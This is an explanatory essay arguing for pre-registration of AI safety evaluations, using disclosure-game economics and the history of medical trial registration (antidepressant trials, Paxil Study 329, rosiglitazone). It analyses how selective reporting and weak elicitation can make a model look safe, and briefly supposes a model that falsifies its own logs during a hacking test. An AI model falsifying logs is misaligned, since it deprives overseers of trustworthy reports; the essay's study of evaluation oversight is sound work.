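# Pre-registration of AI safety evaluations as a defense against selective presentation of evidence

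## What does it mean to pre-register a safety evaluation?

Pre-registration means recording a time-stamped plan of a study before anyone knows its results. Medical researchers register clinical trials this way, and many psychologists and economists now register their experiments. A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, in order to judge the model's risk. It might measure whether a model can guide a beginner through growing a pathogen or break into a simulated company network. To pre-register such a test, a developer records beforehand what it will measure, how, and which result would count against the model.

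Very few testers pre-register their safety evaluations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model changes its safety scores, calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" and ranks it as the most important protection against explaining results after the fact.

### Who tests, and what outsiders see

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and run most of the safety evaluations on them. Outside groups also test them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous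 AI abilities, access to their most capable internal models.

But outside testers work by invitation, and they often get days rather than weeks with a model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that testers usually work under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their findings. A developer can also withdraw the invitation. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. About two weeks later, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to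 test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The US government has its own voluntary testing framework but has refused to release key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The public learns about the tests mainly from model reports, which developers publish alongside new models and often title "model card" or "system card". These reports look like scientific papers, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that they often omit basic details of method. *PREP-Eval*, a протocol proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for registering AI evaluations, looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little on why developers chose the tests they reported or whether they had run others.

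Some developers publish no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may well have tested the rest in private, but an outsider can't tell which models were untested and which had results that the company didn't publish.

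### How results become a safety case

In a model report the developer lists evidence. In a safety case the developer argues from it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts:

- an objective, for example that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million;
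- arguments that the system meets the objective;
- evidence for those arguments, including evaluation results;
- a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards.

The developer writes the safety case before a major decision, typically whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then the board, a regulator or another decision-maker receives it. Everyone is supposed to treat the system as unsafe until they find the argument for its safety convincing.

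For the systems of 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketch what they call an "inability argument". Roughly, the argument is that the model scored low on certain evaluations, so it lacks certain dangerous abilities, so it could not cause serious harm even if it tried, so its risk is acceptable. This argument depends on null results, which are results that show no effect, no harm or no dangerous ability. It also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated tries. A model will also score low if testers don't put enough effort into elicitation.

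Suppose a developer runs five evaluations of one dangerous ability, and the model scores low on three and high on two. A safety case that cites only the three low scores is still logically valid. A reviewer can check the methods, scores and code for those three evaluations and never learn that the other two exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists internal evaluation results among the things that developers know and outsiders often do not. Some of this secrecy is justified, because the details of a biological weapons evaluation could help someone trying to make such a weapon.

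### Four kinds of selective presentation

Selective presentation means showing the results, analyses or comparisons that favor a conclusion and leaving out those that do not. It comes in at least four kinds, which an example from McCaslin and colleagues helps to tell apart. They imagine a model that takes a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Under standard conditions it averages 47.3% over repeated runs, and its best run reaches 68.8%. With extra software around it, higher limits on text and time, and the best of five tries, the average rises to 63.7%. Human experts average 62%. The developer could therefore make the model look well below the experts, about level with them or above them by choosing which of these accurate figures to report.

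The crudest kind of selective presentation is to leave out a test. For example, a developer might run three biology evaluations, find that the model does alarmingly well on one, and describe only the other two in the model report.

Outcome switching means reporting a different main measure from the one in the plan without disclosing the change. Here the developer planned to judge the imaginary model by its best run, which came out at 68.8%, but leads the report with the average of 47.3%.

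A developer can also choose among analyses after seeing their results. This is possible because there are usually several defensible ways to run, score and analyze a test, a freedom called analytic flexibility. For example, a developer might score the same answers twice, once counting every refusal as a failure and once leaving refusals out, and publish whichever version makes the model look less capable. Unlike outcome switching, this can happen even if there was never a plan. *Safety Under Scaffolding* lists 29 dimensions along which its own analysis could vary. Even with only two options for each, more than 500 million different analyses would be possible. It also found that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it.

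The last kind concerns the threshold, the result or level of capability that the developer has said in advance will trigger a safeguard or a decision. For example, a developer announces that it will bring in stricter safeguards if a model scores above the expert average. The model does, and the developer then writes in its report that the test turned out to be a poor guide to real danger.

That explanation could be right, since tests are sometimes poor guides and a refusal can count either way. None of the four kinds requires a false statement, and a developer can do the last three in good faith. This is partly why they are so hard for an outsider to spot in a finished report.

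### Four commitments under one name

People use "pre-registration" for at least four separate commitments.

Declaring that it will run a test takes a developer little more than a time-stamped entry in a registry, a database of test plans and results that someone other than the tester maintains. The time stamp and the outside maintainer both matter, because a plan on the developer's own server does not prove when the developer wrote it.

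A developer can commit to how it will run the test and analyze the data by registering an analysis plan, which specifies the main measure, the number of runs, the scoring rules, and the treatment of refusals. If the developer hopes to find "no difference", the plan also needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference it will treat as too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* registered a margin of two percentage points either way for its main comparisons. To conclude that a piece of software leaves a model's safety score unchanged, the researchers have to show that the plausible range of the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. If they had set the margin after seeing the data, they could have widened it until the result fit.

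A developer can decide before testing which results will trigger which decisions. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will move a model into a higher risk tier if the model meets three of five conditions. One condition is that the model scores above the expert average on at least two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

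A developer can also promise to publish or file the result of every registered study, whatever it is. This duty is called results reporting.

| What the developer does | Which commitment answers it | What an outsider can then notice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a test and never mentions it | Declaring the test, plus the promise to report | A registered test with no result beside it |
| Switches the main measure | Fixing how the test will run and how the data will be analyzed | A headline number that differs from the planned one |
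| Picks one analysis among many | Fixing how the test will run and how the data will be analyzed | Which analyses were in the plan and which the developer added |
| Moves the threshold | Fixing which result triggers which decision | A crossed threshold without the decision that should follow |

The commitments depend on each other. A promise to report every registered result does little to prevent selective reporting if the developer registers only the tests it expects to go well. Without an analysis plan, a developer can also decide whether a threshold is met by choosing the measure. The imaginary model is "above the expert average" on the measure that gives it 68.8% but not on the one that gives it 47.3%. Carro and colleagues note that researchers can file a plan in a time-stamped public repository and keep it hidden until they decide to release it, but a hidden plan does not guard against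 unreported tests unless somebody outside the company knows it exists.

Actual proposals and practices include different subsets of these commitments. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an internal "preregistration" in which staff write up the background, the methods, the scoring and even a draft of the report before they get access to the model. The institute says this is for quality control under time pressure and does not present it as a promise to publish. McCaslin and colleagues use the word for the decision rule. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes registering the kinds of harm, the sampling, the decision criteria, and the lowest rate of harmful behavior that the test should be able to detect. Its deadline for registration is the deployment decision, which could come after the tests. A company that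 says it pre-registered its evaluations therefore tells readers little unless it also says which commitments it made, when it made them, and who holds the plan.

### Templates and audits

With a reporting template, the developer fills in a standard form after the testing. *STREAM* is a template for chemical and biological evaluations. Its questions include how many questions the test had, who graded the answers, which tools the model could use, and how human experts did. McCaslin and colleagues state that it addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations themselves. Still, some questions bear on selection, namely whether the developer also tested under other conditions and with what results, which findings would have overturned the conclusion, and whether the developer had registered that interpretation of the results in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another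 reporting scheme, includes a question about whether a public, time-stamped plan existed before the evaluation was fully built.

A template can record that a registration took place, and an honest developer who completes one will disclose a good deal. But if a developer leaves out an embarrassing evaluation, the template can't reveal the omission, because nobody started a form for that evaluation.

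Pre-registration differs from frontier AI auditing, which Brundage and colleagues define as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor with that access could go through a company's computing records and find an evaluation that was left out of the report. Pre-registration fixes choices before the results can influence them, even if the developer runs every test itself. It doesn't remove the developer's interest in the outcome, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* lists independent evaluation as a separate reform because no reform of method resolves a conflict of interest. Auditors can also choose among analyses after seeing the results, so they have as much reason to register a plan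 as developers do.

### Changing the plan, and looking around

Testers can still change a bad plan or follow up a surprise after registering. Carro and colleagues consider deviations from the registered plan completely acceptable as long as the tester explains them clearly. *STREAM* likewise lets a developer change its registered interpretation of a result, provided the developer says so. If a broken tool makes a model fail half its tasks, the tester should fix the tool, run the tasks again and record both the fix and the rerun.

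A pre-registered plan needs to leave more room for elicitation than for any other part of a safety evaluation, because nobody can know which prompts will work on a model before trying them. The AI Security Institute therefore registers the procedure for tuning prompts and tools, but not the final prompts and settings.

Pre-registration also allows unplanned exploration, as long as testers label it as such. They need the label because a tester who spots a pattern in the data and then cites the same data as proof has not tested the pattern. *Reproducibility* (2025) warns against presenting "postdictions", explanations formed after seeing the results, as predictions, and argues that registration is valuable because it lets readers tell the two apart. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers present unregistered results as exploratory or preliminary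 and fully describe how they searched for the setup they reported.

In safety work, labeling a finding as unplanned matters more when the finding is reassuring than when it is alarming. For example, testers might get a worrying overall score and then find a subset of questions on which the model looks harmless. If they instead set out to measure hacking and notice that the model falsifies its own logs, they should report it and act on it at once, and a registered follow-up can establish how often it happens.

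## Why can readers not simply discount a favorable report?

The right discount for a favorable report depends on how many tests the developer ran, and readers of a finished model report usually can't find that out. Readers who suspect that a developer shows only its good results therefore usually don't know how far to mark down its reports. If they did, they could correct for the selection themselves, without a registry.

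### One pass out of how many?

In a simple example, a model is either safe or unsafe and takes a set of pass-fail tests. A safe model passes any one test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe model with probability 0.3. For a given kind of model, the tests are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chance of passing another.

Suppose the developer names one test in advance, the model passes it, and safe models pass it three times as often as unsafe ones. Readers should then multiply their prior odds that the model is safe by three. Someone who started with even odds should now put the chance that it is safe at 75%.

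Now suppose the developer runs ten tests and publishes a single pass without mentioning the other nine. A reader can conclude only that the model passed at least one of the ten. A safe model almost always does, but an unsafe model also does with probability 0.97, since its chance of failing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. The published pass therefore favors "safe" by only about 1.03 to 1, and the reader who started with a 50% belief that the model was safe should move to about 51%.

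The wording in the model report could be identical in both cases. But if the model had failed that test, the developer would have reported the failure in the first case, and in the second would have reported some other test that the model passed.

If the developer reports all ten results, eight passes and two failures, the evidence is much stronger. Unsafe models fail with probability 0.7 and safe ones with probability 0.1, so each pass multiplies the odds of "safe" by 3 and each failure divides them by 7. Eight passes give odds of 6,561 to 1, and the two failures reduce them to about 134 to 1. So a developer with a safe model has a lot to gain from reporting every result, provided it can convince readers that it has done so.

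Without that assurance, readers who see eight passes and nothing else could be in any of these situations:

| Tests run | Failures left out | What the full record would favor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Safe, by 6,561 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 | Safe, by 134 to 1 |
| 12 | 4 | Safe, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 13 | 5 | Unsafe, by 2.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 12 | Unsafe, by about 2.1 million to 1 |

No fixed discount works for all five rows. If readers always divide the apparent odds by 50, they get the second row about right, but they undervalue the developer that hid nothing and still trust the one that hid twelve failures. Doctors who read published antidepressant trials had the same problem, because drug companies had left many unfavorable trials unpublished.

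### Why a seller might volunteer bad news

Two economists argued in 1981 that, under certain conditions, self-interest alone will lead people to disclose all their evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, they assume a box with no label is empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best by stating the number.

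Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. In the ten-test example, a reader who knows there were ten tests and sees eight passes will conclude that the model failed the other two. That puts the odds at 134 to 1, the same as after a full report, so the developer gains nothing by hiding the failures.

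This argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman requires that sellers can't lie, that disclosing and checking a fact takes almost no money or effort, and that buyers reason correctly and know the seller has the information. The ban on lying is perhaps the least troublesome for AI, since developers can present evidence selectively without saying anything false. Easy disclosure is harder to assume. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain his ulcer research to a patient only by teaching the patient four years of medical school. A biology evaluation can be about as hard to explain to a layperson, and the developer may also have good security reasons for withholding the details.

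Milgrom notes that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that the number of data items could instead be treated as unknown and impossible to check, but he does not explore that case. Someone reading a model report is usually in that situation, unable to tell how many results there were.

Readers who know how many tests were run may still not have time to read every result. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can consider only a few observations, the salesman can be expected to pick the most favorable ones, and a rational buyer will assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a report on a model has room for only three of ten test results and shows three passes. At face value, the passes favor "safe" by 27 to 1. But 62% of unsafe models would pass at least three of the ten tests, so the correct figure is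 about 1.6 to 1.

Readers tend not to be suspicious enough to discount a favorable report. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender holds private information and decides whether to show it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Readers of model reports rarely get feedback on their guesses, because they seldom find out what a developer left out.

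### When silence has an innocent explanation

Even readers who reason perfectly may be unable to tell whether a missing result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. One answer is that investors can't be sure the managers have such information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later article, explains how this uncertainty defeats the argument about apples. Some sellers stay silent because they have nothing to disclose, so a seller with bad enough news can stay silent too and be mistaken for one of them.

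We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a developer gains from this. In a simple case, there is one test, and readers think it equally likely that the developer ran it or didn't. The developer publishes a pass but not a failure. If the model is safe, readers hear nothing with probability 0.55, because half the time there was no test, and in a tenth of the remaining cases the model failed. If the model is unsafe, they hear nothing with probability 0.85. Silence is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe, while an admitted failure would be 7 times as likely.

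The developer with a failed test prefers silence even if readers are 90% sure that the test took place, because silence then counts against the model by only 3.8 to 1. The advantage disappears only when readers are certain that the test took place. A developer that never ran the test also comes under some suspicion and has no way to clear itself.

A registry can remove most of the uncertainty about whether results were left out. Once a developer has registered ten tests, readers who find only eight results know that two are missing, and they can ask for them or count them as failures. If the developer had a good reason for dropping a test, readers can expect it to give that reason.

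*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) finds that a rule about order also helps, in a model close to the ten-test example. A sender observes a sequence of good and bad signals and can cut it off at one end, but can't remove signals from the middle. In equilibrium the sender discloses at least the longest stretch with the largest surplus of good signals over bad. Suppose a developer must report its tests in order but may stop at any point, and its results are pass, pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, fail. It has to report the first failure to get credit for the two passes that follow. A numbered log of tests would work similarly, although a developer could still stop before the last two failures.

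Without such records, outsiders sometimes discover by accident that a developer has withheld results. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes a case in which investors learn some bad news independently, and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. The release reveals that the managers had been withholding that information. An AI developer would expose itself in the same way if it answered an outside group's alarming result with a milder one of its own from months before.

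In these models, chance determines who has information. An AI developer, however, decides whether to run a test, so it can also avoid bad news by not running one. Pre-registration doesn't prevent this, because a registry can't list a test that nobody planned.

### Why let the developer write the plan?

A regulator could avoid much of this by choosing the tests itself. But the developer knows more about its model, including which tests are feasible and which are likely to be informative. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) studies how a decision-maker can use such knowledge when the person who has it also has a stake in the outcome.

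Their model is a game between an analyst and a decision-maker, for instance a drug company and a regulator. The regulator first commits to a rule for its decision. The company, which has private knowledge, can then send a message such as an analysis plan. Next it sees the data and picks which results to report, and the regulator applies its rule to the plan and the reported results. The company always wants approval. It can't falsify results, but it can hide them because the regulator doesn't know which results exist.

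Kasy and Spiess illustrate the game with an experiment at two sites. As the regulator sees it, the first site has a 90% chance of producing data and the second a 50% chance. The regulator wants to approve a useless treatment at most 5% of the time, and it could use any of these rules:

- It takes the reported results at face value. The company then reports only what helps, and the error rate rises above 5%. In a version with ten sites, a useless treatment gets through almost half the time.
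- It insists on results from both sites. This controls the errors, but both sites produce data only 45% of the time, so the regulator would turn down even an obviously effective treatment more often than not.
- It looks only at the first site. An obviously effective treatment now gets through 90% of the time, but the regulator wastes whatever data the second site produces.
- It asks for a plan. The company, which in this example already knows which sites will work, names them in advance. The regulator then judges the named sites together and refuses approval if any of their results are missing. An obviously effective treatment gets through 95% of the time, and no data go to waste.

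The general result for hypothesis tests is similar. The company may choose any test that would keep false approvals within the limit if all the data were reported, and the regulator applies that test while assuming the worst about every result the company doesn't report. The company must send a message with its choice before seeing the data, because otherwise it would describe whichever sites looked best as the ones that mattered. Kasy and Spiess prove that the regulator can't use the company's expertise at all without an advance message, and that no such message is necessary if the two sides want the same thing.

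Counting every missing result as a failure penalizes honest developers whose tests break. If a developer registers ten tests, passes eight and loses two to faulty software, its evidence is worth 6,561 to 1, but readers will credit it with only 134 to 1. In a numerical example by Kasy and Spiess with two experimental treatments, the average chance of detecting a real effect under the best plan was 52% when both treatments were sure to be available, and 32% when the first had a 50% chance of being available and the second 70%. For a plan simple enough to write down easily, the chance fell from 50% to 26%, and the best simple plan ignored the first treatment. A developer facing this rule would likewise benefit from registering tests it is confident of finishing.

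The model also leaves out the effort of writing plans, which can be large. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) notes that researchers usually can't foresee every contingency and work out the best response to each. It mentions one project whose authors registered ten additional plans, 368 pages in total, to explore new outcome measures in follow-up papers. It proposes that researchers report the registered analysis as planned and, if the data show that another would have been better, report that one next to it.

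Two further assumptions of the model fit AI developers badly. In the model, the company writes its plan before it sees the data, but an AI developer can often run a test privately, look at the score, and then register the test as if it were new. The model also assumes a regulator that can refuse approval. Where the developer itself decides whether to release an AI system, outside readers can assume the worst about a missing result, but the developer may release the system anyway.

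### Tests that go wrong together

Even a complete record can mislead if the tests are not independent. Evaluations of the same model often share testers, prompts and tools, so if elicitation is poor in one, it is probably poor in the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared setup is too weak to make any model fail. If the tests were independent, ten passes out of ten would favor "safe" by 59,049 to 1. With the 20% chance of a weak setup, they favor it by only 2.4 to 1, because one unsafe model in five would get a perfect record from the weak setup alone.

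Eight passes and two failures still favor safety by 134 to 1, since the two failures prove that the setup could detect a problem. A perfect record can therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than one with failures in it. Registering the tests in advance does not change this, and it does not help when tests are so easy that dangerous models pass them too. Real evaluations also lack reliable figures to replace 0.9 and 0.3, because nobody knows how often an unsafe frontier model would pass. Even readers with the full record still have to judge how much evidence each pass provides.

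## Why did medicine make companies register their trials?

Drug companies had to tell the US government about their trials in advance long before they had to tell doctors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, requires a company to register every trial it intends to use to support an application. The company must say beforehand exactly how it will collect and analyze the data, and must later submit the raw data and the results of the planned analyses. But doctors learned about drugs mostly from journals, and companies and editors decided what appeared there. Researchers could therefore use the FDA's files to compare the trials companies had run with the trials doctors could read about.

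### What the journals left out

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, made this comparison for 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved since 1987. They gathered the FDA's reviews, some obtained under freedom of information law, and found 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, they noted whether the FDA had judged it positive on the main measure in the trial's plan. They then looked for a matching journal article and asked the company if they couldn't find one. Few articles said which measure was the main one, so they used the first comparison of drug and placebo that each article reported.

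| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as positive against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA counted 74 trials, of which 38 (51%) were positive. Eleven articles presented a trial as positive even though the drug had shown no significant benefit on the planned main measure. Nine of these articles omitted that result, and two reported it but gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

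Turner and colleagues also measured how much larger the drugs' benefit looked in journals than in the FDA's data. They used a standard effect size, which is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data for all the trials and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from missing trials and 0.04 from the way journals reported the trials they did print.

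The inflation ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. Even if a doctor had known the average inflation and cut every published effect by a quarter to correct for it, they would have misjudged many of the drugs and could have ranked them wrongly.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo once all its trials were combined, so selective presentation had exaggerated a real benefit. The study covers a single class of drugs and doesn't examine their harms. It also probably counts as unpublished a few trials that appeared in articles covering several trials at once. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld results or journals had rejected them. The difference matters for the remedy, because a company with a duty to publish a negative result needs somewhere else to put it if no journal will accept it.

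Journal editors and Congress had already acted by the time this study appeared in January 2008. A scandal over paroxetine, one of the 12 drugs, had added to the pressure on them.

### Study 329

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold paroxetine in the United States as Paxil. According to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*, the company sponsored five trials of the drug in children and adolescents under a federal law that rewarded such testing with six more months of patent protection. In one of them, Study 329, researchers gave 275 adolescents with major depression paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo. In 2001, an article in a leading child psychiatry journal reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for ages 12 to 18.

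A 1998 company memo discussed how to release the data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". According to KFF Health News, the memo allegedly recommended a full article on only one trial, a favorable one, and the 2001 article was the result. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a writer at a medical communications company wrote every draft of the article. The named authors have denied that it was ghostwritten.

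Even this trial looked favorable only on certain measures. The claim that paroxetine worked rested on four measures that were not in the trial's protocol (Fraguas, 2016, *Reanálisis del estudio 329*). *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalyzed the data and found no significant benefit on any measure the protocol did include. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, according to MDedge. Differences at least that large would occur about one time in five even if neither drug worked.

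The reanalysis also found more psychiatric harm on paroxetine than the article had suggested. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* describes how the researchers went back to the original case forms for 34% of the patients and reclassified some side effects. The original team had recorded some events as "mood lability" that the reanalysts considered suicidality. Registering the main measure would have exposed the switch in the benefit claims, but not this problem, which came from how the original team classified side effects.

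In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped prepare a misleading article. The journal that published the article didn't attach a warning to it until September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other publications had cited the article 451 times. A judge later dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

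### The register that came out of a lawsuit

In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, sued GSK for "repeated and persistent fraud". He alleged that it had suppressed data from at least four trials of paroxetine in adolescents, as Dyer (2004) reported in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*. No law at the time required GSK to publish the trials, so Spitzer argued that a company deceives its customers by promoting a drug as remarkably safe and effective while withholding results that challenge the claim. This was a novel use of consumer-protection law, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*. GSK replied that it had already released the data through posters, letters to health professionals and talks at meetings. It settled to avoid long and expensive litigation,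 a spokeswoman told CBS News.

The settlement that August cost GSK $2.5 million. Its 2002 sales of Paxil for mood disorders in children and adolescents had been $55 million. The more important part was a promise to post summaries of its trial results online. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* gives the main terms:

- By the end of 2005, GSK had to post every trial it had completed since December 27, 2000, and any older trial likely to matter to a doctor's judgment.
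- For drugs already on sale, it had ten months from the end of each later trial.
- For new drugs, it had ten months from the day the drug first went on sale.
- It had to advertise the register in seven prominent medical journals.

According to Kondro (2004), in *New standard of disclosure*, each summary had to cover benefits, side effects, and whether the company had changed the method midway or stopped the trial early. The requirement lasted ten years.

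The terms required GSK to report its trial results but not to pre-register the trials. GSK ran the register itself, and nobody outside the company held the trial plans. The deadline for reporting a new drug's trials also applied only if the drug went on sale, so GSK could leave trials of failed drugs unreported.

GSK began with 65 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that it sold as Avandia. Thirty employees needed a month to assemble them.

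### A heart-attack signal in the posted results

The FDA had approved rosiglitazone because it lowers blood sugar. Most people with diabetes die of heart and blood-vessel disease, but the early trials were too small to show whether the drug made such deaths more or less likely. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) combined trials to find out. They screened 116 and kept 42 that met their criteria and had recorded at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. They found 35 of the 42 through GSK's register, and 26 of those 35 had never appeared in a journal.

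Across the 42 trials, 86 patients on rosiglitazone had heart attacks, compared with 72 on other treatments or placebo. The rosiglitazone groups were larger in total, so the crude rates were nearly equal, at 0.55% with rosiglitazone and 0.59% in the comparison groups. But the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients, so Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each trial and then combined the comparisons. One large trial, for example, put about twice as many people on the comparison drugs as on rosiglitazone. After this adjustment, the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone, with a plausible range from 3% to 98% higher. The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were an estimated 64% higher, but the range just included no difference.

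Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that these figures were fragile. The trials were not designed to study the heart, most had no central check on what counted as a heart attack, and reclassifying a few events could have shifted the result. In *Rosiglitazone* (2009), Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari reanalyzed the trials with other reasonable methods because results based on so few events can vary substantially with the method. Ronald Krall of GSK made a similar objection in *Cardiovascular safety of rosiglitazone* (2007), but also disclosed that GSK's own analyses in 2005 and 2006 had pointed in the same direction as Nissen and Wolski's.

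In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated an increased risk from rosiglitazone, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. The drug got a boxed warning that year. In 2009 the final results came in from RECORD, a trial designed to study the drug's effects on the heart and blood vessels. Its 4,447 patients had about the same rate of cardiovascular hospitalization or death with and without rosiglitazone, but too few had heart attacks to show whether the drug affected that risk, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. European regulators still suspended the drug in 2010, and the FDA restricted its use. But in 2013 the FDA concluded that RECORD's data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). Two years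 later, the FDA ended the last of its special safety program for the drug (FDA, 2015).

The dispute reopened when researchers obtained individual patient records for 33 of the trials, which they analyzed in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020). In the table, 1 means no difference, and higher values mean more heart attacks on rosiglitazone.

| Evidence | Relative odds or rate of heart attack | Plausible range |
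|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials, mostly from posted summaries | 1.43 | 1.03–1.98 |
| RECORD, one trial | 1.14 | 0.80–1.63 |
| 2020 analysis, patient records from 33 trials | 1.17 | 0.92–1.51 |
| 2020 analysis, adding 103 trials without patient records | 1.09 | 0.88–1.35 |

All four estimates are above 1, but the last three are also compatible with no effect. The evidence on heart failure is firmer. In the patient records, the odds of heart failure were 54% higher on rosiglitazone, with a range from 14% to 109%.

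The 2020 analysis also found that the register's summaries missed heart attacks. Earlier researchers had relied on GSK's summaries for 29 of the trials with patient records, and in 26 of those the records showed more heart attacks than the summaries did. The register let outsiders raise a serious question that they would have missed from journals alone, but its summaries weren't complete enough to answer it. Registering only the main measure of each trial would not have been enough to raise that question, because the measure was usually blood sugar. The evidence about heart attacks came from side-effect tables that GSK had to post whatever they contained.

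### How the rules grew

GSK's settlement bound only that company. The general rules came in stages, before and after the settlement, and most closed a gap left by an earlier rule. In the table, "phase 1" means the first small trials of a drug in people, which mainly test safety and dosage.

| Rule | Who must register | By when | When results are due | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov (opened 2000) | Sponsors testing whether drugs work against serious or life-threatening diseases | 21 days after the trial opens to patients | No duty | None specified |
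| Journal editors' rule (announced 2004, in force 2005) | Anyone who wants to publish a trial in a participating journal | Before the first patient enrolls | No duty | The journal rejects the article |
| US law of 2007 | Sponsors or lead researchers of most drug and device trials under FDA rules, except phase 1 | 21 days after the first patient enrolls | One year after the last measurement of the main outcome, if the product is approved | Up to $10,000, then up to $10,000 a day if the violation continues 30 days after notice; loss of federal grant money |
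| US final rule of 2016 (in force 2017) | As in 2007 | As in 2007 | As in 2007, but also for unapproved products, with a possible delay of two more years | As in 2007, adjusted for inflation |
| EU regulation of 2014 (applied from 2022) | Sponsors of drug trials in the EU, including phase 1 | Before the trial starts | One year after the trial ends | Each country sets its own |

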